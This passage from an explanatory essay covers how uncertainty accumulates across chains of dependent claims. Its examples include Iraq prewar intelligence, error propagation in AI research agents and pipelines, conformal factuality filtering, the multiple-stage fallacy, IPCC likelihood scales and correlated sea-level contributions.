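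### What "90%" means at the end of a chain

Suppose an appendix to the memo argues in five steps that the town will have to dig a tunnel under its river. The author labels each step 90%, meaning it is 90% likely if all the earlier steps are true.

| Step | If the earlier steps are true | Together with all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The town will grow to 60,000 people by 2040 | 90% | 90% |
| Most of the new homes will be on the east bank | 90% | 81% |
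| The east bank will need a new main pipe | 90% | 73% |
| The pipe will have to cross the river | 90% | 66% |
| The crossing will need a tunnel | 90% | 59% |

If the tunnel is needed only when all the other steps hold, its probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But the appendix ends with "The crossing will need a tunnel (90%)", and a council member who turns straight to that line will probably budget for a tunnel as if it were nearly certain. The 90% is the tunnel's probability given that the other steps hold, which is 31 percentage points higher than its marginal probability.

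The author could also have meant all five labels as marginal confidences. If each step can be true only when the one before it is, and the first and last steps are both 90% likely, then every inference from one step to the next must be certain. All the doubt is then about population growth, and the whole argument has a 90% chance of holding. The same five labels therefore fit both an argument with 59% support and one with 90%, and the reader can't tell from the page which one she is reading.

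An AI system that states its confidence after each sentence does so with its earlier sentences in context. It may well treat those sentences as true and report confidence that is conditional on them, without saying so.

### Carrying the doubt forward

The general rule for a conclusion C drawn from premises A is

P(C) = P(C if A is true) × P(A) + P(C if A is false) × P(not A)

The second term is easy to forget. Even if the argument in the appendix fails, the town might need the tunnel for another reason, such as corrosion in the old pipe under the bridge. If A is the first four steps together, with a probability of 0.656, and there is a 20% chance of a tunnel when any of them is false, the probability of a tunnel is 0.9 × 0.656 + 0.2 × 0.344, or 66%. The conclusion can therefore be more likely than 59%, which measures only how far this argument supports it.

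In a long chain of inferences, a claim's probability if the previous claim is false (*q*) can matter more than its probability if the previous claim is true (*h*). Suppose that *h* is 90% and *q* is 30% at every step, and that earlier claims make no further difference. If the first claim is 90% likely, the next four have overall probabilities of 84%, 80%, 78% and 77%, and no later claim falls below 75%. In general, when *h* and *q* stay the same, the overall probabilities approach *q* / (*q* + 1 − *h*). If *q* is zero and *h* is below 100%, they approach zero. An author who gives only *h* for each inference therefore doesn't give readers enough information to work out how likely the final claim is.

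Conditional labels do have the advantage of being easier to update. If the engineer learns that most new homes will be on the east bank, she can keep the conditional labels on the later steps and multiply again from there, whereas marginal labels would all need new values. Either kind works as long as the author says which it is.

### The tanker truck

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) defines "layering" as building an assessment mainly from previous judgments without substantial new reporting. The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful, provided that analysts carry the uncertainty of the underlying judgments into the new one. It found that US intelligence agencies had failed to do this in a few significant instances in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

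One of the committee's examples began with a truck:

1. Analysts treated the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of activity related to chemical or biological weapons.
2. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely on the basis of that judgment, the estimate said that Iraq had renewed production of chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it added in the last year.

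The analysts attached no probabilities to these steps. If each had been 70% likely given the one before, the argument from the truck would have supported its conclusion with 34% probability. In the estimate, they did hedge about the stockpile, writing that they had little specific information and that 100 tons was probable and 500 possible. But those hedges expressed doubt about the amount, and a reader could not have learned from them that the judgment was based on inferences from a truck.

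Analysts had other reasons for suspicion, including Iraq's failure to account for its old weapons, so the second term of the rule was not zero. The committee agreed that these reasons could have led analysts to conclude that Iraq might have kept some materials from before 1991. But these reasons gave much less support to the claim that Iraq had made more in the past year, and it was this claim that made the program appear to be growing. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpile and no credible sign of production since 1991.

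Here analysts mistook several rounds of interpretation for evidence, whereas with Curveball they had mistaken one source for several. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also described a circular argument. Analysts attributed the lack of clear evidence of weapons programs to Iraq's vigorous efforts to hide them, and they believed in those efforts because they were sure the programs existed. The rule for carrying doubt forward doesn't work for a circular argument, because each claim's probability depends on the other's.

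### Errors that spread through an agent's work

A deep research agent reasons partly from its own summaries, so a false claim in an early summary can shape later searches. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the working records of six agents. They chose 100 questions that tended to cause errors, including 25 they had altered so that no correct answer existed. They split each record into single claims and planned actions, then compared the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved.

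To trace how errors depended on one another, the researchers drew an arrow from an earlier error to a later one if a program that judges whether one text implies another rated it very likely that the first false claim implied the second. They also drew an arrow if a language model judged that the agent had planned an action based on an unsupported claim. They then followed the arrows backward to the original error. Only the agents from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their intermediate work for this analysis.

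For the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. Early errors have more later steps to affect, so this is not strong evidence that they are especially harmful. If errors were spread evenly over the work and every pair were equally likely to be linked, the share would still be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. The links between errors are uncertain too, since two false claims may imply one another only because the agent misread the same page twice.

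The five agents that revealed their plans also rarely planned actions based on earlier unsupported claims. Between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were based on one, while between 22% and 32% of all claims were unsupported or cited the wrong page. The first range doesn't include claims that an agent inferred from other claims. Still, the results from Zhan and colleagues give more reason to worry about agents making new mistakes than about old ones leading to more. They also found that agents used less of what they retrieved as the work went on, even when the later pages were more relevant, which would make an early mistake harder to correct.

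Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely a claim is to be false when the claim just before it was false. The models wrote long factual answers without searching. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when the previous one was unsupported. The ratio rose steadily with model size, reaching 1.71 at 8 billion parameters.

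The larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim whether or not the previous claim was supported, although the title suggests that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives chances of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The ratio grew because the larger model improved most after supported claims. Error rates over a whole answer followed the same pattern. On one set of questions, the smallest model's error rate rose by about a seventh, from 63% to 72%, while that of a model with 32 billion parameters more than doubled, from 11% to about 28%.

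Neighbouring claims can also fail together because they concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti partly allowed for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. An experiment on six models provides better evidence. As each model wrote, a stronger model also scored the possible next words. Where the two models' scores differed sharply, Chakrabarti steered the weaker model away from the words with the most unusual differences. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result shows that later errors can be avoided after an answer has started to go wrong, although here this took help from a better-informed model.

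Variation in meaning between repeated answers is a common warning sign of a false claim. This sign was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. A confidence label based on this variation would therefore give less warning about the more common kind of false claim. The models tested were small and wrote from memory, so the size of the effect in a current research agent is unknown.

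### From a wrong number to a smooth sentence

A false claim can also become harder to recognize as other claims are inferred from it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to write financial analysis. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it.

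In one illustration, a researcher reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, a writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and a reviewer approves the reasoning. By then a checker would have to question a plausible explanation about supply chains, and the number that could have exposed the mistake may be several steps back.

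In the experiment, 346 false numbers were planted in the researcher agent's output on 140 questions. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false numbers at that stage, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. The share caught by a program that compared numbers with reference data fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Some of this decline may be harmless, since later agents left out some of the false numbers altogether. In a second experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report.

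That second experiment tested when to check the numbers. A program that checked them only at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place. When the same program ran at each handover between agents, it left 16.2%, and the share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20% to 69%. Most of the benefit came from the first handover, where the check caught 75.4% of the errors. Report quality fell from 4.44 to 3.93 on a five-point scale, mainly because agents sometimes removed a false number without adding the correct one.

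The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the checks between agents passed corrections on, whereas the check at the end could only report problems. An end check that sent the report back for repair might have done much better. But early checks are also easier, since a checker can compare "$71.2 billion" directly with a filing. Similarly, the engineer in the tunnel appendix can check where the planned homes are more easily than whether a tunnel is necessary.

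### Scores that depend on earlier claims

Scoring each claim separately can mislead when later claims are inferred from earlier ones. *IUQ* gives the example of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then writes a biography consistent with the mistake. Further samples produce similar biographies, so each claim appears well supported. When the researchers ask about the profession alone in a new session, the model gives conflicting answers.

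The method turns this into a procedure. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers them several times without seeing the original text. It then estimates what share of the answers contradict the claim or those before it. Call that share *u*. Each claim also inherits some of the unfaithfulness of earlier ones:

weight of claim *i* = *u*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ₋₁ × e^(−λ) + *u*ᵢ₋₂ × e^(−2λ) + …

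The constant λ sets how quickly the influence of an earlier claim fades. The final score combines this weight with how many other sampled responses support the claim.

On biographies, the average AUROC across six models was 0.864, compared with 0.841 for the best competing method. On other factual topics it was 0.740, compared with 0.723. Most of the gain came from the separate questions and very little from the inheritance. In a test on four models, removing the inherited part lowered the average AUROC only from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on other topics. Two other ways of carrying unfaithfulness forward did worse than not carrying it forward.

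One likely reason is that the formula uses distance in the text to estimate dependence. A claim about a man's birthplace loses credit because it comes right after a false claim about his job, while a claim ten sentences later that depends on the job loses almost none. A better method would have to identify which claims depend on which others.

### Filtering with a graph of what follows from what

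Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) use such a map in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. Their method removes risky claims from an answer until what remains meets a chosen standard. An earlier version judged each claim separately, so it could keep a step while deleting another that the step depended on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates this problem using the proof that √2 is irrational, where "*p*² is even" makes sense only if "*p*² = 2*q*²" is kept.

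The stricter standard is *coherent factuality*. Every retained claim must follow from the retained claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. The procedure is:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A language model draws a *deducibility graph*, with an arrow from each claim to any claim that relies on it. The arrows may not form a circle.
3. Each claim gets a risk score. The simplest version generates five alternative answers and gives a high risk to claims that seldom reappear.
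4. For every possible cut-off, the program keeps the claims whose risk is no higher, then drops any claim that has lost one it relies on.
5. On a set of example problems, people judge which of these retained sets are coherent and factual. This shows how high the cut-off can go in each example before a mistake gets in.
6. The program picks a cut-off that would have been safe in the required share of examples and applies it to new answers.

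Suppose the memo's author inferred the rise in bills (claim 8) from the loan repayments (claim 7), and that claim 7 has a risk of 0.4 and claim 8 a risk of 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.3, the older method deletes only claim 7, leaving claim 8 without its basis, while the graph method deletes both.

Choosing the cut-off from examples is a form of *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns rough scores into a guarantee about how often a procedure succeeds. With *n* examples and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off must be safe in at least (1 − α)(*n* + 1) of them, rounded up. For 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is 90 examples. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that

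1 − α ≤ P(the whole retained set is coherent and factual)

This statement covers all the retained claims together, so it gives the kind of joint probability that ten separate labels do not. It requires the new problem to be *exchangeable* with the examples, which roughly means that they all come from the same pool and their order carries no information. It holds even if the graph is wrong, as long as people judge the retained sets directly. A second result, which does depend on a good graph, is that the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1) if every unfiltered answer contains an error.

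The guarantee is an average over problems, so a procedure can meet it while doing well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. An empty answer also counts as a success because it contains nothing false. If 30% of answers were empty and 90% of all answers met the standard, only 86% of the non-empty answers (60 of every 70) would meet it. The share of claims the procedure keeps is therefore as important as its success rate.

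On competition mathematics problems, the method kept close to 80% of claims while meeting the standard in 90% of answers, and nearly 90% of claims while meeting it in 85%. GPT's error rate was 28% on its own. When GPT made a second attempt by completing filtered answers, the rate fell to 11% with answers that the graph method had filtered at the 90% level, and to 17% with answers from the older method.

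Some later versions check claims during writing instead of afterwards. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to control factuality as the model generates its reasoning, with the target that the retained reasoning contain no false claim. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each scientific step as it appears and have the model try another route when one fails. They report that 91.7% of the output on a set of physics problems was scientifically valid, but only 50.1% of the final answers were correct. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, so the gain over other methods is uncertain, but the inconsistencies are too small to explain the gap between valid output and correct answers.

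None of this is easy to apply to a long report. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because facts about a life mostly don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also struggled with long answers that made many claims. A more basic obstacle for the council's memo is that choosing a cut-off requires many earlier memos whose claims people can judge true or false, and nobody can yet do that for claims about 2040.

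### Multiplying too many stages

Readers who know that doubt accumulates can also overestimate how much. In August 2015, FiveThirtyEight's founder Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall (0.5⁶ is 1.6%), but Trump won the nomination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, criticized the method in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky called the error the multiple-stage fallacy and described three ways to commit it. Forecasters can multiply probabilities that don't take earlier successes into account. They can overlook other routes to the same outcome. They can also avoid probabilities close to 1, so that adding stages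 makes any outcome look unlikely.

A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong one passes each stage with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. Before the race, every stage has a 50% chance. But the chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27

The chance of passing all six stages is about 27%, roughly seventeen times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the six 50% chances. A candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong and has an 82% chance of passing the second. After a candidate has passed four stages, the chance of passing each remaining one is 90%. The stages share a cause, just as the memo's claims share a forecast. Multiplication requires the chance of passing each stage given that the candidate passed the earlier ones, but the 50% figures don't take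 earlier results into account.

Even so, Silver's total could have been reasonable, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out. It says the more likely mistake was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would still face even odds at each remaining one. If Trump had a 74% chance of then passing both of the last two stages, a total of 2% requires only a 2.7% chance of passing all of the first four. According to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, Silver later wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't just get unlucky" but had made a big mistake.

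Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning in this way, which goes too far. Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities is always valid, and the errors come from the probabilities people assign. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the prospects for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

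Another commenter defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the early stages of cryonics would go well. If those stages did go well, something surprising must have happened, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful, and the later stages would then be more likely to go well too. Making this adjustment across some thirty separate probabilities is very hard, even for someone who knows he should.

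The number of steps in an argument is also partly the author's choice. An author who splits one 90% step into three and labels each of them 90% has lowered the combined probability to 73% without learning anything new. To keep it at 90%, each would need to be about 97%. A useful check is to estimate the conclusion's probability directly as well, and to look for the reason if the product of the steps' probabilities is far lower.

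In Singh and Pawar's example from AI systems, checks at three handovers missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. They multiplied these rates to predict that 10.6% would survive, but measured 16.2%, and attributed the gap to differences in how agents wrote the numbers. But all three checks together missed 23.1%, almost as many as the first check alone. An error that got past the first check had a 94% chance of getting past the other two, whereas multiplying their separate rates gives 43%.

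## How scientific assessments state dependent uncertainties

Scientific panels review thousands of studies and publish long lists of findings, many of which share models, data and assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, labels the uncertainty of each finding separately, so its authors can assign the labels without considering how the uncertainties depend on one another. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, asks its experts to estimate how uncertain the final conclusion is, and they have to consider dependence to do so.

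### The IPCC's two scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales. One of them, *confidence*, describes how well the science supports a finding. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then combine the two judgments into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". A confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't stand for 80% or any other number.

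*Likelihood* terms are set phrases that express probability. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%, with matching terms for unlikely outcomes. The ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome could have a probability of 67% or 97%. Authors who know enough to give a narrower range should state it in numbers.

When one finding (an effect) depends on another (its cause), Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to judge and report the certainty of each separately. Scientists may doubt that a cause will occur but be almost sure of its effect if it does, and readers should be told about the effect if it would be disastrous.

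Following this instruction would greatly improve the ten-claim memo. Its author would write that the town has a 90% chance of growing to 60,000 people, and that each of the ten claims has a 98% chance of being true if it does. If the town grows, the chance that at least one claim is false is then at most 10 × 2% = 20%. The probability that all ten are true is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, whatever other links exist between them. With the original labels, this probability could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Using the IPCC's phrases instead of exact numbers would lose much of this gain. If the author called growth "very likely" and the claims "extremely likely" (an optional extra term meaning 95–100%), the guaranteed minimum would be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

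Authors must also write a *traceable account* in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind a key finding. It may cover the assumptions the finding is conditional on and how the authors combined several lines of evidence. If authors can give only an order of magnitude and their judgment is particularly sensitive to an assumption, they should also assess their confidence in that assumption. The US intelligence directive discussed earlier doesn't include this step. But each account covers only one finding, so if two findings rest on the same model, no author has to point out the link, although a reader may discover it by comparing the two accounts.

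Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when several independent lines of it agree, but they don't explain how to tell whether the lines are independent. They do suggest a way to reduce dependence among an assessment's authors. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so each author could write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### Combining two labelled findings

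Suppose an IPCC report calls two outcomes likely, and a planner wants to know the chance that both will happen. The guidance note has no rule for this. The probability ranges do set a minimum, which depends on whether the planner can assume independence:

| Label on each finding | Two findings, independent | Two findings, any dependence | Ten findings, independent | Ten findings, any dependence |
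|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 44% | 32% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Very likely | 81% | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| Virtually certain | 98% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

(Each figure is the lowest possible probability that all the findings are true.)

Two outcomes that are each "likely" on the IPCC's scale can be "unlikely" together. If each has a 66% probability, the probability of both can be as low as 32%, which falls just inside the IPCC's range for "unlikely". Giving the combination the weaker of the two labels is safe only if the less likely outcome can't happen without the other one. Confidence levels are even harder to combine because they have no numbers. If a conclusion needs one finding with high confidence and another with medium confidence, the IPCC's guidance note doesn't settle whether the conclusion deserves medium or low confidence.

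No rule for combining findings could be right in general if it used only their labels, but authors could describe how the findings people are most likely to combine depend on one another.

IPCC authors also disagree about what the labels mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth assessment in 2018. They asked which probability range best represented each of four labels, both on its own and in sentences from IPCC reports. One of these sentences expressed high confidence that a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century was very unlikely. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within the range in the guidance note.

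| Label | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The scoring was strict enough that someone who took "likely" to mean 60–90% was marked wrong, although most of that range is inside the official one. Still, of the scientists who named a single discipline, 29% gave no correct answer in eight attempts. About half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists reported following the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 81% of the physical scientists, though only 16 physical scientists answered.

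When the label included medium instead of high confidence, the ranges were wider and closer to 50%. Many authors therefore seem to let doubt about the science change the probability, although the guidance treats the two as separate. Kause and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some authors considered the scales interchangeable and others used confidence to judge the quality of the likelihood estimate. A reader who combines two findings based on the same model can't tell whether their authors counted doubt about that model once, twice or not at all.

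### Adding up sea-level rise

Sea level is a good test case because the quantity that matters is a sum. Seawater expands as it warms, glaciers and ice sheets lose ice, and people change how much water stays on land by pumping groundwater and filling reservoirs. Scientists often project each contribution with its own model and add the results. The averages simply add up, but the uncertainties don't. For three contributions with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ and correlations *r*₁₂, *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃,

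Var(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2*r*₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2*r*₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2*r*₂₃σ₂σ₃

Suppose each of three contributions averages 20 cm and has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The total averages 60 cm whatever the correlation between them. Its standard deviation is about 17 cm if the contributions are independent, about 24 cm if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 30 cm if they are perfectly correlated.

If the uncertainties follow bell curves, a city that wants a sea wall with only a 5% chance of being too low should allow for a rise of 88 cm if the contributions are independent and 109 cm if they are perfectly correlated. If it builds for 88 cm and the contributions are perfectly correlated, the wall has a 17% chance of being too low.

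Dependence can also make a total more certain. When Greenland loses ice, its gravity attracts less seawater, so the sea near its coast falls. Warming therefore raises the local sea level through expansion and lowers it through ice loss, so an error in the estimated warming partly cancels out in the total. These two contributions can be positively correlated worldwide but negatively correlated near Greenland, so a single global correlation can mislead a planner on a particular coast.

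Le Bars (2018), in *Uncertainty in sea level rise projections due to the dependence between contributors*, used two models to study why the contributions to sea level rise are correlated. Most of the correlation came from uncertainty about future global temperature, which affects almost every contribution, much as the population forecast affects every claim in the memo. Many projections had assumed the contributions were independent, which Le Bars found understates both the uncertainty of the total and the chance of an extreme rise. The total was as sensitive to the dependence between contributions as to the uncertainty in a single contribution such as Greenland's ice, so estimating the correlations may deserve as much effort as improving the model of one contribution.

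Some experts calculate an estimate twice, once assuming total independence and once assuming total dependence. Climate Change Post (2022) describes a group that did this for high-end sea-level rise and got 0.72 to 1.27 m by 2100 under independence. Doing both calculations takes little extra work and shows how much the assumption matters. However, the nuclear engineers who used the same two extremes for earthquakes found neither satisfactory, and a city choosing the height of a sea wall still needs to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

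### Asking experts what goes together

The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 specialists about them at two workshops. The specialists considered three processes in each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica: the accumulation of snow, the runoff of meltwater and the discharge of ice into the ocean. For each process, they gave a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. (The true value has a 5% chance of being above the 95th percentile.)

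Few people can state a correlation coefficient from experience, so the researchers asked conditional questions instead. If discharge from Greenland is above your median, what is the probability that runoff is above its median? If discharge is above your 95th percentile, what is the probability that runoff is above its 95th percentile? For independent processes, the answers are 50% and 5%. Someone who sees a strong link might answer 80% to both. The second question is necessary because two processes can be almost unrelated in ordinary conditions and still reach their extremes together. Statisticians call this *tail dependence*.

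The memo's author could likewise state how likely water revenue is to fall short (claim 7) if connection fees fall short (claim 6). That probability is 68% because both claims depend on the same forecast. It would be 10% if the claims were independent.

Even a few quantities require many such questions. Nine processes form 36 pairs, and Bamber and colleagues asked about only ten of them, plus three links between ice sheets. They assumed that these links accounted for all the dependence. They asked only about 2100 with 5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and applied the answers to other dates and to 2 °C of warming.

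### What a copula does

To calculate a total from these answers, the researchers used *copulas*. A copula describes how uncertain quantities go together without describing the quantities themselves. It does this by working with percentiles. A 30 cm contribution from Greenland might be at the 80th percentile of Greenland's own distribution, and a copula gives the probability of finding it together with, for example, West Antarctica's 75th percentile. A computer can then estimate the total as follows:

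1. Draw a linked set of percentiles from the copula, such as the 90th for Greenland and the 85th for West Antarctica.
2. Look up the amount of sea-level rise at each percentile in that ice sheet's own distribution.
3. Add the amounts to get one possible total.
4. Repeat thousands of times to see how often each total occurs.

If the ice sheets are independent, every percentile for West Antarctica is equally likely, regardless of the percentile drawn for Greenland. If they are perfectly correlated, a 90th percentile for one always comes with a 90th percentile for the other. Analysts can switch between these copulas without changing any of the separate estimates, just as the memo can have the same ten labels with or without a shared forecast.

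The choice of copula matters most for extreme values. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) lists several copulas and the chance each gives that one quantity is above its median, or above its 95th percentile, when the other is too. A Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve, and a Gumbel copula, which links high values more strongly, can both give a 70% chance for the median. For the 95th percentile, the chance is then 31% with the Gaussian copula and 50% with the Gumbel. With the Gaussian copula, the link keeps weakening as values become more extreme, so analysts who choose it out of habit can badly underestimate the chance of two disasters at once.

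Kurowicka and colleagues used these methods to recalculate how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 with 5 °C of warming:

| | Independent processes | Dependence from the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 59 cm | 59 cm |
| Median | 48 cm | 44 cm |
| 95th percentile | 148 cm | 165 cm |
| Chance of more than 2 m | 1% | 4.8% |

Dependence leaves the average unchanged and lowers the median. The 95th percentile increases by only 11%, but a rise of more than 2 m becomes almost five times as likely. Reporting only the 11% increase would make dependence look like a minor correction. In the 2019 study, dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%, and a reader could easily have missed how much that mattered for the worst outcomes.

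Readers who add up published percentiles make the opposite mistake. For 2300 with 5 °C of warming, Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentiles of the ice sheets' sea-level contributions at 498 cm for East Antarctica, 378 cm for West Antarctica and 332 cm for Greenland. These add up to 1,208 cm, but the 95th percentile of the total is 966 cm. The sum would be right only if all three ice sheets always reached their extremes together. If they were independent, the 95th percentile of the total would be 823 cm. The chance of all three exceeding their 95th percentiles would then be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

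### How far to trust judgments about dependence

An expert's judgments about separate pairs of quantities can contradict each other. If A always goes with B and B always goes with C, then A and C can't be independent, but someone who considers one pair at a time may not notice. One expert judged that Greenland's runoff and accumulation were unrelated overall but strongly linked at the extremes, and that both were strongly linked with discharge. None of the five kinds of copula that Kurowicka and colleagues considered could reproduce all these answers. The closest fit gave a 47% chance that runoff and discharge would be extreme together, while the expert had given 70%. An AI system that labelled the dependence between every two claims in a report could easily produce labels that can't all be true, too. Naming a common cause and giving each claim's probability with and without it, as in the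 memo, avoids the problem.

Nobody has tested how well the experts judge dependence. The researchers weighted them by their answers to 16 ice-related questions with known answers, but each question concerned a single quantity. Only eight experts received any weight, and two of them together held more than half. With 5 °C of warming, one of those two expected the ice sheets to add an average of 79 cm to sea level by 2100, while the other expected 43 cm. Across all eight, the 95th percentile ranged from just under 1 m to 2.1 m. The choice of experts therefore affected the 95th percentile much more than the decision whether to include dependence.

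Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dependence between the ice-sheet components of sea-level rise*, compared expert judgment with two other ways of estimating how the three ice sheets depend on one another. They looked at 2100 under very high emissions. The assumed correlation could change the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' total contribution to sea-level rise by about 50%. Global temperature, which all three ice sheets respond to, explained little dependence between them, but collections of ice-sheet models suggested that East and West Antarctica may be strongly linked. Treating these two as perfectly correlated, a simple way to include that link, raises the 95th percentile of the total by about 12%. Most of the 50% therefore comes from correlations that the model results do little to support.

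Grandey and colleagues considered only the ice sheets, while Le Bars included contributions such as the expansion of seawater. This difference may explain why Grandey and colleagues found that global temperature had a weak effect, while Le Bars found that it was the main source of correlation. Uncertainty about how an ice sheet behaves can be so large that uncertainty about temperature has little effect.

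Using measurements of past ice loss, Jackson, Juselius and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the dependence between recent changes in polar ice sheets*, also found a significant relationship between Greenland and West Antarctica, and a trend in both that followed the amount of heat in the ocean. This doesn't contradict the link within Antarctica. Two ice sheets can shrink together because the world is warming, even if a scientist who underestimates future loss from one is no more likely to underestimate it from the other. Adding up projections requires knowing how their errors are correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that sea-level modellers have had to make assumptions about this correlation because the ice sheets' joint behaviour is still uncertain.

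### Climate models with common ancestors

The IPCC also relies on collections of global climate models from different research centres. Centres adopt parts of one another's code, so the models are not independent. In *Climate Model Genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman used the models' output to draw a family tree, and models with a common origin tended to be close together on it.

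For years, the usual practice was to weight all climate models equally. Suppose three near-identical models each project 4 °C of warming, and two unrelated models project 2 °C and 3 °C. The plain average is 3.4 °C, but it falls to 3 °C if the three near-identical models count as one.

Weighting models only by their skill doesn't solve this. Bamber and colleagues compare their weighting of experts with a method that weights climate models by how well they reproduce a known record, such as regional air temperatures in the 20th century. Two copies of a good model would both score well and count twice. Knutti and colleagues therefore proposed a weight that takes both skill and similarity into account, in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence* (2017). For model *i*,

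weight = e^(−(*D*ᵢ/*a*)²) / (1 + the sum over all other models *j* of e^(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*b*)²))

*D*ᵢ is the distance between the model's results and observations, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the results of models *i* and *j*. The constants *a* and *b* set how quickly poor results and similarity, respectively, reduce the weight. A model unlike any other has a denominator of 1, so it keeps the full weight its skill gives it. If it has one exact copy, *S*ᵢⱼ is 0, the denominator is 2, and each of the two gets half that weight. If the only similar model is at distance *b*, the denominator is 1.37 and each gets 73%. The US government's *Climate Science Special Report* (2017) weighted models by skill and independence.

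Two teams may get similar results because both describe the climate well, not because their models have a common origin, and the formula then penalizes them for their accuracy. This should happen more often as all models improve. Records of which centre adopted whose code would distinguish common origin from shared accuracy better than the models' output can, although teams with no code in common may still have learned from the same textbooks.

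The IPCC's sixth assessment relied less on counting models. To project global temperature, it combined model results with observations of past warming and a separate assessment of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The added evidence helped because some newer models projected implausibly fast warming. These lines of evidence are still partly dependent, since scientists also use climate models to interpret the observations.

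### EFSA and the uncertainty of the conclusion

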